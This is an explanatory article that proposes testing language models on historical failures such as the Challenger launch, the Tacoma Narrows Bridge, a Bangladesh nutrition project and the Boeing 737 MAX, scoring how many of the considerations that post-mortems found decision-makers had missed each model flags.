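# Using historical policy failures to test whether AI notices what decision-makers missed

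## The proposed test and the ideas behind it

A language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of writing, that produces text in reply to text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and people sometimes use them to check plans. A council officer might paste in a draft scheme, or a hospital manager a proposal to merge two wards, and ask what it leaves out. *A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (2026) recommends asking for a premortem, in which the user tells the model to assume that the plan has failed and then asks for the story of the failure, its early warning signs and the "biggest hidden assumption".

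The model will usually give a long, sensible answer. The council officer can't tell whether it includes the problem that will make the scheme fail, because a list of ten reasonable concerns looks much the same with or without that problem. Nobody can yet quantify how often such answers include it.

Past failures might offer a way to measure how well a model notices what decision-makers missed. After a programme, a machine or a medical treatment fails, somebody often writes a post-mortem, an official or scholarly account of why it failed. Many post-mortems list points that the people in charge never considered. A tester could give a model the plan as it stood on the day of the decision, ask what is missing, and count how many of the listed points the model identifies.

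### The test in four steps

1. The tester assembles a *decision file*: the documents that the decision-makers had, or could have had, on the day.
2. The model reads the file and answers an open question about what the plan overlooks. Each distinct consideration in its answer is one *flag*.
3. The tester takes out a *reference list*, drawn up beforehand from post-mortems and hidden from the model. It holds the *omitted considerations*: relevant points that people could have known at the time, that never came up in the deliberation, and that could have changed the decision.
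4. The tester compares the flags with the list and works out a score.

Take an invented town that replaces eleven winding bus routes with five straight, frequent ones. Fourteen months later the number of passengers has fallen by a fifth, the council brings back most of the old network, and an auditor writes a report. The decision file for this case would hold the consultant's proposal, the passenger counts, the draft timetable, the budget and the minutes of two public meetings. It would not hold the auditor's report, which supplies the reference list. The auditor found four points that nobody had raised:

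- The last bus leaves the hospital fifteen minutes before the evening shift ends.
- The consultant counted passengers in August, when the schools were closed.
- Passengers who change buses at the new interchange must cross a main road with no crossing.
- The timetable leaves no room for the breaks in the drivers' contract, so buses run late.

Given only the file, the model produces eight flags. One is that August counts leave out schoolchildren, and another is that people changing buses will have to cross a busy road. Both clearly match what the auditor wrote. A third flag, that the timetable "may not suit people who work irregular hours", is loosely related to the hospital problem but mentions neither the hospital nor the last bus. The other five are unrelated to anything the auditor wrote.

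Two numbers describe how the model did.

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{items on the reference list that at least one flag matches}}{\text{all items on the reference list}}$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{flags that are valid and worth acting on}}{\text{all flags}}$$

A strict tester credits the model with two of the four items, a recall of 50%, but a lenient one also accepts the remark about irregular hours, which raises recall to 75%. To measure precision, suppose a bus planner from another town reviews all eight flags and finds five valid and worth acting on. The auditor never mentioned one of these five, a warning that the ticket machines cannot sell a single ticket for a two-bus journey. Precision is five out of eight, or about 63%.

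In much of machine learning, precision means the share of flags that appear on the list. On a strict reading, that gives two out of eight here and counts the ticket machines against the model, even though they were a good point that the auditor missed. Separating the two judgments avoids this. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026), a study of models that write grading checklists, also separates them, measuring recall by matching against a reference set and assessing usefulness separately.

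The test needs to measure both recall and precision. A model that listed two hundred worries about the buses might well reach 100% recall, but the council officer would not read them all. If the test measured only precision, a model that raised only the August counts would get a perfect score despite missing three quarters of what went wrong.

### From one case to a benchmark

A single town is weak evidence, because with four items on the list, one disputed match moves recall by 25 percentage points. A usable test needs many cases and one scoring rule for all of them, which researchers call a benchmark. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) adopts a three-part definition of the term: a dataset, a metric, and a community of researchers that uses both to compare methods. In the proposed test, the decision files and reference lists would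 be the dataset, recall and precision would be the metric, and the community would have to come later.

Hundreds of cases and a dozen models produce more flags than people can read carefully, so testers usually use a *judge model*, a second language model that decides whether a flag matches an item on the list. Its decisions depend heavily on its instructions. The surviving instruction in *The Coverage Selection Gap* requires "the same issue, about the same entity/schedule/provision", so the remark about irregular hours would probably not count as a match.

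*Remembered as Brief* (2026) uses judge models to study a related problem, in which assistants drop important facts because they remember that a user likes short answers. Two judge models from different companies grade each critical item in an answer as present, vague or absent, and an item counts as dropped only if both mark it absent. "Vague" would suit something like the irregular-hours flag. The judges agreed on 82% of 39,195 items, so nearly one verdict in five depended on which judge gave it. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and runs from 0 (chance level) to 1 (perfect agreement), was a respectable 0.63.

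A model's *training cutoff* is the date after which its training text contains nothing, or very little. If the auditor published before the cutoff, the report may have been in the training text, and the model's "foresight" about the buses could be memory. Testers would therefore prefer failures that came to light after the cutoff. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn against relying too heavily on the published cutoff. Developers announce it to tell users when a model's answers become unreliable, and they do not guarantee that the training text contains nothing later. The model's release date is a much firmer limit, at least for what is in the model itself.

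### Why failures attract test designers

Policy answers are seldom simply right or wrong, so a policy benchmark is harder to mark than a mathematics one. Even after the bus network has collapsed, residents may disagree about whether frequent, straight routes were worth a longer walk to the stop. *POLIS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for government tasks, says that policy analysis involves normative considerations and a plurality of values, which existing tests do not cover adequately. Cambridge's Bennett School (2025) similarly criticises tests that cannot assess how a model handles conflicting interests.

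One response is to stop scoring answers as right or wrong and measure what models tend to recommend. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, did this for foreign policy with Scale AI, a company that builds data and tests for AI developers. Their experts wrote 400 scenarios, a hundred each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, each with two or three courses of action. In one, a state has declared a border treaty unequal and therefore void. The disputed land holds important natural resources, and the neighbouring state regards the matter as settled. The model must recommend that the first state either accept its neighbour's position or move troops into the area. The team then put real countries into the roles (such as India and Pakistan, the United States and Mexico, or France and Germany), which turned the 400 scenarios into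 66,473 questions.

Jensen and colleagues put these questions to seven models, and the answers differed a good deal. On the two-option questions about escalation, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose force about 17% of the time and a small Llama model about 45%, according to the project's web page, CSIS's *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*. CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* reports that all the models were more likely to recommend escalation to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia or China. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) added an eighth model, DeepSeek V3, which was among the more escalatory ones. Developers have long since replaced all of these models, so the percentages are mostly of historical interest.

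Even if the figures were current, the benchmark could not settle whether 17% is prudent or timid. Jensen and colleagues write that their evaluation has no "specific ground truth", and Scale AI describes it as a measure of decision-making tendencies, not of definitive correctness. The designers had reviewers check that the options in each scenario were reasonable enough to pose a real dilemma, which deliberately removes the right answer. The benchmark is useful to a foreign ministry that wants to know which way a model leans before using it, but it would tell the council officer nothing about the buses.

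Other tests have right answers because they ask narrower questions. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports*, a study from the research institute RAND, Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues (2026) gave models claims about policy reports and asked them to rate how faithful each claim was to its source on a six-level scale of truthfulness. The models were right 48% to 54% of the time. One can check such answers against the report, but a model could get them all right and still be unable to identify what a plan lacks. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) takes its answers from published research in economics and social science, so it can grade a model on what a policy did. That is closer to the proposed test, but it still doesn't measure whether a model notices what the policy's planners overlooked.

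Failures seem to offer a way around the difficulty. Residents may never agree on whether the new bus network was a good idea, but they can agree on whether anybody checked when the hospital's evening shift ends, because that is a question of fact. The auditor has also already done the interviews and read the minutes, so the tester can use the findings without repeating that work.

### Three premises

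All this works only if three things are true.

The test assumes that post-mortems correctly identify what decision-makers missed, but the auditor might be mistaken. Perhaps the councillors did discuss the hospital, in a corridor, and decided that a taxi scheme would do. Or the drivers' breaks may look important only because the network failed, which would be hindsight bias, the tendency to find an outcome more foreseeable once one knows it. If post-mortems often go wrong in these ways, a high score means that the model thinks like an auditor, which might be useful but isn't the same as noticing what a plan lacks.

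The test assumes that the model can take it without already knowing the answer. The obvious threat is contamination, where the model remembers the published report. The decision file can also give the answer away, because whoever assembles it knows how the decision turned out. If the hospital's shift rota is the only staffing document in the file, for example, a model needs little foresight to remark on it.

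The test depends on testers counting matches fairly, which is hard. In the bus case, the score was either 50% or 75% depending on whether one vague sentence counted as a match. Generous marking favours models that write in generalities, since "consider the needs of all user groups" could match almost anything an auditor might list. Strict marking can penalise a model that sees the real problem but describes it from a different angle than the auditor. Precision is no easier to measure, because somebody has to decide whether a flag that appears in no post-mortem was worth acting on.

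The premises are independent. Even a perfectly fair count against the list is worth little if the list is bad, or if it is good but the model has memorised it.

### The nearest existing tests

As of early December 2026, no published benchmark appears to combine all four steps. Several come close to one or two of them.

*SafeSceneReason* (2026) starts from suitable raw material, more than 80,000 public accident reports by American safety agencies. But it turns the reports it keeps into ready-made questions about images, so the model never has to work out what to ask. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) does leave that to the model, testing whether it picks up needs that a user has implied but not stated. The marking criteria are fixed before the model replies. However, the 198 dialogues are invented and concern things like packing a car for an event.

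*KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) comes closer to real decisions. Of its 223 tasks, 185 come from incidents in professional life, such as a takeover offer with a 48-hour deadline, and the model has to recognize without prompting what kind of problem it faces. The hidden notes record how an experienced practitioner would read the situation. They are expert opinion and don't draw on any inquiry into what the people involved overlooked.

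*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) is the closest work to the scoring step. A model receives ten to twelve planning documents about a military crisis and writes a brief. A judge model then marks the brief against a hidden list of points that experts say a competent staff would make (1,257 points across ten crises). If an auditor's list replaced the experts' list, this would be very nearly the proposed test. But the crises are fictional, so there were no real decision-makers who could have missed anything. The list sets a standard for good staff work, and its points may not resemble the problems that cause real plans to fail.

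Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Action*, come closest to the proposed test in how they build their cases. Their benchmark, HypoArena, has 988 cases from six fields, including safety investigation. For the safety investigations, AI agents remove the conclusions and statements about causes from a finished expert document but keep the measurements and times. The model under test must then propose explanations. Because the accident has usually already happened, a model could be good at explaining what went wrong but bad at seeing trouble in advance.

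Zhong and colleagues also considered scoring answers by matches against a reference list, but rejected this because they argue it undervalues plausible hypotheses that aren't on the list. They have a judge model pick the better of two answers to the same case, then combine thousands of these verdicts into a ranking. This is a reasonable answer to the problem of the ticket machines, but it doesn't provide the number the council officer wanted, because the top-ranked model can still miss most of what matters.

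## What counts as an omitted consideration

The auditor's four points about the buses could all go onto the reference list because the case was invented and simple. Real post-mortems mix points that nobody thought of, points that were raised but ignored, and facts that emerged only later. A tester has to decide which of these belong on the list before counting anything.

### Four conditions

An omitted consideration meets all four of these conditions:

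1. *Relevant.* It bears on whether the plan would work.
2. *Knowable at the time.* A competent person could have found it out before the decision, with the information and methods of the day.
3. *Absent from the deliberation.* As far as the record shows, nobody put it to the people deciding.
4. *Able to change the decision.* A sensible person in their position, on learning it, might have delayed, altered or dropped the plan.

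The hospital bus case clearly involves an omitted consideration. Staff could not get home on the bus, and anyone who checked the shift rota would have seen this. Nobody raised the problem, and the council could have fixed it by moving one departure.

Dropping a condition changes what the test measures. The first condition, relevance, is needed even though a point that could change a decision is usually relevant to it. Suppose the local newspaper was about to attack the bus scheme. If the councillors had known, they might have postponed the vote, although the article had no bearing on whether the buses would run well. Without the relevance condition, a model would lose marks for failing to predict bad publicity.

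Dropping the second condition turns the test into fortune-telling. If a factory on one of the routes closed without warning eight months later, no reading of the file would reveal it, and a model that named the factory would probably be remembering the auditor's report. Without the third, a model can score by summarising the minutes. Without the fourth, the list fills up with small truths, such as a walk to the library that is forty metres longer, and a model that finds thirty of those beats one that finds the hospital. (How much more the hospital should count than a lesser omission is a matter of weighting, which comes after the list exists.)

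The fourth condition refers to a sensible person because a council too stubborn to listen to anybody would have no omissions if the tester asked what the real councillors would have done.

### Points that look like omissions

Four kinds of point turn up in post-mortems and are easily mistaken for omissions. Small changes to the bus story produce each of them.

- **Raised and overruled.** A driver tells a public meeting that the timetable leaves no room for breaks, and the chair replies that it does.
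- **Raised and given too little weight.** The proposal mentions on page 31 that the passenger counts come from August. Everybody reads this and moves on.
- **Unknowable.** The factory closes.
- **Concealed.** The consultant also has counts from the school term, which make the scheme look bad, and leaves them out.

The driver's objection and the note on page 31 are already in the file. A model that repeats them may give the council a useful reminder, but it hasn't noticed anything the council missed. Nobody outside the consultant's office could have stated the concealed counts, so they stay off the list of omitted considerations. But the councillors could have seen that their only counts came from one month in the summer, so that gap can go on the list.

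### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), usually called the Rogers Commission, traced the disaster to a joint in the right-hand booster rocket. The joint's rubber seals, called O-rings, had failed to hold back hot gas. Rubber stiffens in the cold, and the morning was exceptionally cold for Florida.

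The risk that cold weather might stop the Challenger boosters' O-ring seals from working does not belong on the reference list, because engineers raised it the night before the launch, as the Rogers Commission established from their testimony. Morton Thiokol made the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed them. On a conference call between the two, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly said that a cold O-ring fills a gap about as well as a brick does. Listeners asked him to quantify the concern, and he said he had no data to do so. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, then recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the coldest they had been on any earlier flight. The forecast for the launch was about 26°F.

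George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty, during which a senior colleague told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. They then recommended launching. The concern about the cold was therefore raised and overruled.

Damage to the seals had been under discussion for much longer. In August 1985, managers from Thiokol and Marshall told NASA headquarters that the seals were a critical matter but that it was safe to keep flying. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the launch, called this pattern the "normalization of deviance". The Public's Radio's *40 years after challenger lingering guilt and lessons learned* summarizes her finding that, because the risk had not yet caused a disaster, flights continued even while engineers were studying it. On that account, people knew about the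 seal damage but gave it too little weight, so a reference list of omitted considerations drawn from Vaughan's study alone might be very short.

One thing does seem to have been missing. When the managers considered temperature that night, according to the Rogers Commission, they compared only flights on which the seals had suffered heat damage. Such damage had occurred at 53°F and also at 75°F, so temperature appeared not to matter. The comparison changes once it includes the flights on which nothing went wrong:

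| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with damaged seals |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

Suppose that temperature made no difference, and that the seven damaged flights fell at random among the 24. The chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven is

$$\frac{\binom{7}{4}}{\binom{24}{4}} = \frac{35}{10{,}626} \approx 0.3\%,$$

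or about one in 300. The undamaged flights carry most of this evidence, and nobody on the call had put them on a chart.

In *Visual Explanations*, Edward Tufte, a well-known writer on the display of data, attacked the engineers mainly for failing to draw a simple graph of damage against temperature. Tufte claimed that with this graph, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather".

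Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002) defended the engineers in a paper written with Boisjoly, who was not neutral but knew what information the engineers had. They reply that the engineers could not have drawn the graph because they had O-ring temperatures for only two flights. In September 1985 Boisjoly had requested a list of data that included the air temperature at every launch, but he received none of it. Air temperatures would not have been enough anyway. Before the January 1985 flight the shuttle had stood in the cold for days, so its O-rings were at a calculated 53°F when the air had already warmed to 64°F. Robison and colleagues also argue that Tufte plotted the wrong thing. The engineers mainly feared that gas would get past a seal altogether, and they had good evidence for this in the soot, which was jet black after the 53°F flight and light grey after the 75°F one.

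This dispute is about the second condition, and both sides have a point. The Commission assembled the temperatures after the accident, so they were knowable to NASA, which had four months between Boisjoly's request and the launch. But a few engineers in Utah who learned of the forecast in the afternoon and had to present their case that evening probably could not have gathered them in time.

It is also less clear than Tufte suggests that the graph could have changed the decision. Marshall's managers already knew that seals got damaged. They argued on the call that if the first O-ring in a joint leaked, the second would hold, and a graph of past damage does not refute that. But the flight at 75°F was the main reason for doubting that cold was to blame, and the full record directly counters that reason. The fourth condition requires only that the point might have changed the decision, so the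 graph belongs on the list, at least for a test that treats NASA as the decision-maker.

A second, less famous candidate comes from Lund's testimony. Contractors normally had to show that a rocket was ready to fly, but that evening Thiokol's staff were trying to prove that it would fail, which they couldn't do. Lund told the Commission that he had only realised this days later, and said, "I should have detected that, but I did not". Some participants dispute that the burden of proof shifted. If it did, the shift was relevant, visible to anybody on the call and apparently unmentioned, and it could have changed the outcome.

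### Whose decision was it?

The people who formally approved the launch were not on the call. Jesse Moore at NASA headquarters, the shuttle programme manager Arnold Aldrich and the launch director Gene Thomas all told the Rogers Commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. They also did not know that damage in 1985 had led to a formal constraint on launches, or that Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, had waived it six times in a row. At about 11.30 that night Mulloy telephoned Aldrich to discuss the ships that would recover the boosters from the sea. He did not mention the argument about the seals, which had ended minutes earlier. He later explained that it was a matter for Marshall's level of management and had been resolved.

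The contents of the reference list therefore depend on whose decision the test examines.

| Decision-maker | Already before them | Omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Thiokol's engineers | The forecast, the stiff rubber, the soot | The full flight record, which they had requested in part |
| Managers at Thiokol and Marshall | All of that, and the advice not to launch | The full flight record; arguably, the shift in the burden of proof |
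| Senior NASA officials | The forecast, ice on the launch pad, the recovery ships | The engineers' objection; the constraint and its six waivers |

For the senior officials, even the danger of cold to the seals counts as an omitted consideration. The Commission found no mention of the O-ring problems in several inches of readiness paperwork. *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, records the Commission's view that managers there and at Thiokol "had known (or should have known)" of the hazard and failed to tell their superiors. The hazard counts as omitted whether this was concealment or the ordinary filtering of information in a large organisation.

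A model that received this file could not report what Boisjoly had said. It could still notice that the officials had discussed what the cold would do to drains, emergency showers and fire-fighting equipment, and had not discussed what it would do to the rockets. That is a fair thing to test, but it is a different test from giving the model the engineers' charts and asking what is wrong with them. The tester has to choose the decision-maker first and then write both the file and the list from that person's position. (The case is also so famous that a usable version would need a disguise.)

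### The Tacoma Narrows Bridge

In the *Challenger* case, somebody had recorded the missing facts. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State is a harder case because experts at the time did not understand what destroyed it. The bridge opened on 1 July 1940, and its deck moved visibly in the wind from the start. On 7 November, in a wind of about 42 miles per hour, it began to twist, and within about an hour most of the main span had fallen into the water.

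Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff investigated the collapse for the federal government and concluded in *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (1941) that the bridge was well designed to resist steady loads, but that engineers had "not realized" that wind forces known to have wrecked much lighter and shorter bridges would affect one of this size. STRUCTURE's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940* reprints their conclusions.

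So the danger was in the historical record. Wind destroyed or badly damaged ten suspension bridges between 1818 and 1889, according to *1940 Narrows Bridge*, a history by the Washington State Department of Transportation (WSDOT). Designers later adopted deflection theory, a mathematical approach that relied on the weight of the deck and cables for strength and treated wind only as a sideways push. It allowed them to build longer, lighter and cheaper bridges. Tacoma's designer, Leon Moisseiff, replaced a planned 25-foot-deep supporting truss with an 8-foot solid girder. The main span was 72 times as long as it was wide, compared with 47 times for the Golden Gate Bridge. According to WSDOT's *Lessons from the failure of a great machine*, the engineering professor J. K. Finch reviewed the older failures four months after the collapse and wrote that these difficulties "had simply been forgotten".

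Whether the omission was knowable in 1938, when Moisseiff redesigned the bridge, depends on how the tester words it:

- "The deck will develop torsional flutter", a twisting motion that feeds itself. This was not knowable. Engineers still disagree about details of the mechanism.
- "Wind has made light, flexible decks heave until they broke, and this deck is light and flexible." This was knowable to anybody who read the old accounts.
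- "No bridge of this length has been so narrow and shallow, so experience with the others may not carry over." This was knowable from the drawings.

A tester should write the item as specifically as the evidence of the day allowed, and no more so. The second wording does this. The first relies on physics that was not yet known, and the third is true but would fit almost any record-breaking structure.

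The tester should also be wary of a post-mortem's claim that nobody recognised a danger. Othmar Ammann, one of the three investigators, was a leading designer of suspension bridges and had worked with Moisseiff on a bridge in New York with the same kind of solid girder. The board blamed no individual and held the whole profession responsible. That may well be right, but it was also a comfortable conclusion for a member of the profession. Finch's article is the better guide to what people could have known, because it shows how much evidence was in print.

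Whether a consideration was omitted also depends on the date of the decision. WSDOT's *Aftermath* reports that when the bridge was finished in July 1940, David Glenn, a field engineer for the federal agency that had helped pay for it, warned of design faults and refused to recommend accepting it. The agency accepted it anyway, so for a test set in July 1940, Glenn's warning was raised and overruled, not omitted. The record for 1938 is less clear. State engineers had protested against Moisseiff's solid girders, which their lead engineer, Clark Eldridge, called "sails". A sail catches wind from the side, which deflection theory allowed for, so the protest may have had nothing to do with the heaving and twisting that came later.

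### Gaps in a text and gaps in a plan

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) appears to measure whether models notice omissions. Models received a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and were asked which lines were missing. The 4,302 items used poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to computer code. Answers were scored by F1, which combines recall (the share of missing lines that the model listed) with the share of listed lines that were missing. A perfect answer scores 100%.

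The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2%. The top score was 96% on number sequences but 40% on code. When the researchers added stray lines to the poems instead of removing lines, the three models they tested found nearly all the additions. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores by 35.7% on average. Fu and colleagues suggest that a model's attention mechanism, which links each part of a text to other parts, has nothing to link to where a line is missing. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores are out of date.

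A more lasting limitation of the design, for present purposes, is that the model sees the complete original. An ordinary program that compares two files would score 100%. There is no complete original of the town's bus plan from which somebody cut a line about the hospital. To notice that the hospital is missing, a model has to know what bus passengers need and think about who they are in this town.

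Some real omissions fall in between. Since 1982 NASA had classed the O-rings as parts without a backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle, yet the certificate that declared *Challenger*'s boosters ready did not mention the problems with them. Anyone who compared the list of critical parts with the certificate could have found the gap. The omission of the flights without O-ring damage was harder to notice, because no document had a place where they should have appeared. Noticing it required knowing that a suspected cause needs checking against the occasions when nothing went wrong.

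### When a question counts

A model may also ask about a consideration instead of stating it. For example, "When does the hospital's evening shift end?" doesn't state a problem, but the answer would have revealed one. The question doesn't match any item on the reference list if the list is read strictly.

A question about a risk should count, even if it doesn't claim that the risk is real. At about one in the afternoon on the day before the *Challenger* launch, NASA's managers asked the people responsible whether anything stood in the way of launching the next morning. Nobody reported a problem with the boosters. At about the same time, according to the Rogers Commission's chronology, Lawrence Wear of Marshall asked a Thiokol manager whether the company had any concerns about the predicted cold, given what it had said after the cold flight of January 1985. The manager telephoned Utah, the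 engineers met, and by the evening they were recommending a delay. Wear had not claimed that the seals would fail, but his question led engineers who thought they might to say so.

The two questions differ in how closely they fit the case. The managers' poll could apply to any project. Lund's question to Marshall that night, "what did we miss", was just as general, and Mulloy replied with arguments for launching. A workable rule is to accept a question as a match if it arises from the details of this plan, somebody could have answered it in time, and an honest answer would have revealed the listed item. The tester should also count each question as a flag when calculating precision.

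Boisjoly's request for the launch temperatures meets the rule. If the decision file already contains the request, a model should get credit only for pointing out that it has gone unanswered for four months, not for repeating it. In the bus case, "Have you consulted local employers?" does not meet the rule, because the council could truthfully answer yes and the last bus would still leave the hospital fifteen minutes too early.

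## What programme evaluations, accident reports and abandoned treatments can supply

Famous disasters like *Challenger* are too few for a tester who needs hundreds of cases. Aid agencies, accident investigators and medical journals regularly publish accounts of failure, so they are the obvious places to look for more. But they publish these accounts for their own purposes, and even a good account may not record who overlooked what.

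### A nutrition project in Bangladesh

In the early 1990s almost two-thirds of Bangladeshi children under five were stunted, meaning far too short for their age. In 1995 the World Bank approved a $59.8 million credit for the Bangladesh Integrated Nutrition Project. The project paid local women to weigh children under two every month, advise mothers on feeding, and give extra food to malnourished children and pregnant women. The plan centred on advice because the Bank's staff believed that the way families fed young children did at least as much harm as poverty. They took the design from a project in Tamil Nadu, in southern India, that was reputed to be one of the most successful in the world.

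The World Bank's evaluation department, which reports to the Bank's board, examined why the results in Bangladesh were disappointing. In *Maintaining Momentum to 2015*, published in August 2005, Howard White and colleagues listed each step by which advice should lead to healthier children, then checked the steps against survey data. The advice first had to reach the people who make decisions about food, but it went mostly to mothers, and in Bangladesh men do the shopping. Only 17% of married women in male-headed households decided on daily purchases, and only 10% of those who lived with a mother-in-law. Some of the extra food also went to people it wasn't meant for, as 32% of women said they had shared theirs.

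The philosopher Nancy Cartwright made the case well known outside the aid world. In *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie use it to explain support factors, the other things that must be in place for a policy to work. Teaching a mother about nutrition helps her child only if there is food to buy and she has some control over it. They argue that the designers drew too narrow a lesson from Tamil Nadu, and that the programme there had worked because it taught the person who obtains the food, shares it out and puts the child first. The mother filled that role in Tamil Nadu but often did not in Bangladesh.

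This looks like a strong candidate for a reference list, since anyone could have found it by asking who does the shopping. The evidence that the designers missed it is good but not conclusive. In the World Bank's *Project Performance Assessment Report Bangladesh Integrated Nutrition Project* (2005), White found that the document on which the Bank based its approval refers to mothers 35 times, to husbands once and to mothers-in-law once. But the project also had a discussion group for married couples, so somebody had evidently thought about husbands, although the evaluators found only wives there. A fair wording of the item would be that the plan had no effective way of reaching the people who buy and share out the food.

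Many documents that could go into a decision file survive. White's team could consult a 1985 study of nutrition in Bangladesh, the early proposals, the report of a 1992 preparation visit and the final appraisal. The appraisal also lists a summary of background studies commissioned by UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, but White found that the summary was no longer in the project file and could not trace it. This gap is important because, if the summary discussed who controls food in a Bangladeshi household, the designers had that information and disregarded it.

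White's two reports yield several other candidates for the list, and some fail the conditions for an omitted consideration.

| Point made by the evaluators | Was it knowable by 1995? | Was it absent from the deliberation? |
|---|---|---|
| Husbands and mothers-in-law help decide what the family eats | Yes, by asking families | Almost |
| A mother's weight before pregnancy affects birth weight more than what she gains during it | Yes, from a review published in 1987 | Apparently |
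| The rules for extra food would admit many healthy children | Yes, from a study published in 1992 | Apparently |
| Poor mothers cannot afford to follow the advice | Yes | No. The Bank's own 1985 study had called malnutrition essentially a problem of poverty and rural employment |
| The causes of malnutrition needed more study before anyone chose a remedy | Yes | No. British officials said so before approval |

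The two items in the middle of the table are probably better for a test than the mothers-in-law item, though less famous. The 1992 study, for example, found that 37% of a group of well-off American children would have qualified for extra food under the Tamil Nadu rules. Anyone who had read it could have predicted the result in Bangladesh, where over 40% of the children in the feeding programme were not malnourished.

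The last item shows how easily a critic's complaint can be mistaken for an omission. Anna Taylor of the charity Save the Children told VOA that such projects began with very little analysis of the real causes of malnutrition. White saw good reasons to accept a similar criticism, that the Bank had applied a blueprint. But the British had raised the matter, and the Bank responded with a question-and-answer document, a video and study tours for officials. The point does not belong on the list because the Bank overruled the objection rather than missing it.

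### Did the project fail?

Drawing a reference list from a failed project assumes that the project failed, and the evaluators did not agree that this one had. The Bank department that ran the project rated its outcome "satisfactory". The evaluation department kept that rating after an initial check, but White's fuller assessment lowered it to "moderately unsatisfactory". Save the Children UK had been harsher in 2003. *Thin on the Ground*, The Communication Initiative's summary of the charity's report, quotes its finding of "no difference in the rates of malnutrition" after six years.

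The Bank's nutrition adviser, Milla McLachlan, rejected this. In the Mail & Guardian's *World Bank poverty drive a failure* (2003), she said that data not yet public would show an effect. She pointed to a 35% rise in the number of women having antenatal check-ups, a doubling of those taking iron and folate, and less severe stunting. Save the Children's researchers then published their results in a medical journal, where Levinson and Rohde (2005) replied that the researchers had used "a flawed data set" to give a biased picture. The World Bank's Dhaka office tried to settle the matter with *The Bangladesh Integrated Nutrition Project* (2005), a review of all the conflicting evaluations.

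White's assessment compares the main studies, four of which measured malnutrition in project areas and in similar areas outside the project.

| Study | Severe malnutrition | Moderate malnutrition |
|---|---|---|
| The project's own evaluation, by universities in Dhaka and the United States | Fell 61% from 1996 to 2003 | Rose 21% |
| Save the Children, 2002 | 11% inside, 12% outside | 35% inside, 36% outside |
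| Bangladesh's planning ministry, 2004 | 14% inside, 14% outside | 13% inside, 12.9% outside |
| The Bank's evaluators, end of project | 0.2% difference | 1.2% difference |

The studies conflict less than the people who argued about them did. The 61% fall is less impressive when compared with what happened elsewhere. By the end of the project, the difference between project areas and other areas was no longer statistically significant, even in the project's own evaluation. White suggests that rising incomes and cheaper rice had improved nutrition across the country. McLachlan's figures are mostly about what mothers did, and mothers can attend more check-ups without their children growing any faster.

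A tester could reasonably include the project as a failure if "failure" means falling far short of its targets. It is harder to call the project a waste of money. White calculated that it cost $4,095 per life saved at the end, while giving families rice would have cost $2,223. But the rice figure is a simulation for 1998, when the project's cost was almost the same, at $2,328.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

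Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, killing 189 people. Less than five months later, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. Both aircraft were nearly new Boeing 737 MAXs. On each flight, a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was pointing far too high, and software called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

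Boeing had considered years earlier what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed that analysis in a September 2019 safety recommendation report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance*. Boeing had classed the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", and had assumed that pilots would recognise the unwanted movement immediately and correct it, using either the ordinary controls or a procedure they knew by heart.

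Boeing had checked this assumption in a simulator, but its tests reproduced only the movement, not the sensor failure that caused it. A failed sensor also makes the control column shake, which normally warns of an approaching stall, and triggers warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The pilots on the accident flights had to deal with all of this at once and did not react as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, require manufacturers to consider the combined effect of all the alerts a failure can set off.

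The missing simulation is an excellent item for a reference list because it is specific and a reader could find it by comparing the test plan with a list of the systems that use the sensor's data. Boeing's engineers also could have known before the 737 MAX accidents that contradictory alerts confuse pilots. In 1996 the crew of Aeroperú Flight 603, a Boeing 757, received warnings that they were flying too fast and too slowly at the same time, because a ground worker had left tape over the openings used to measure air pressure. The plane crashed into the Pacific.

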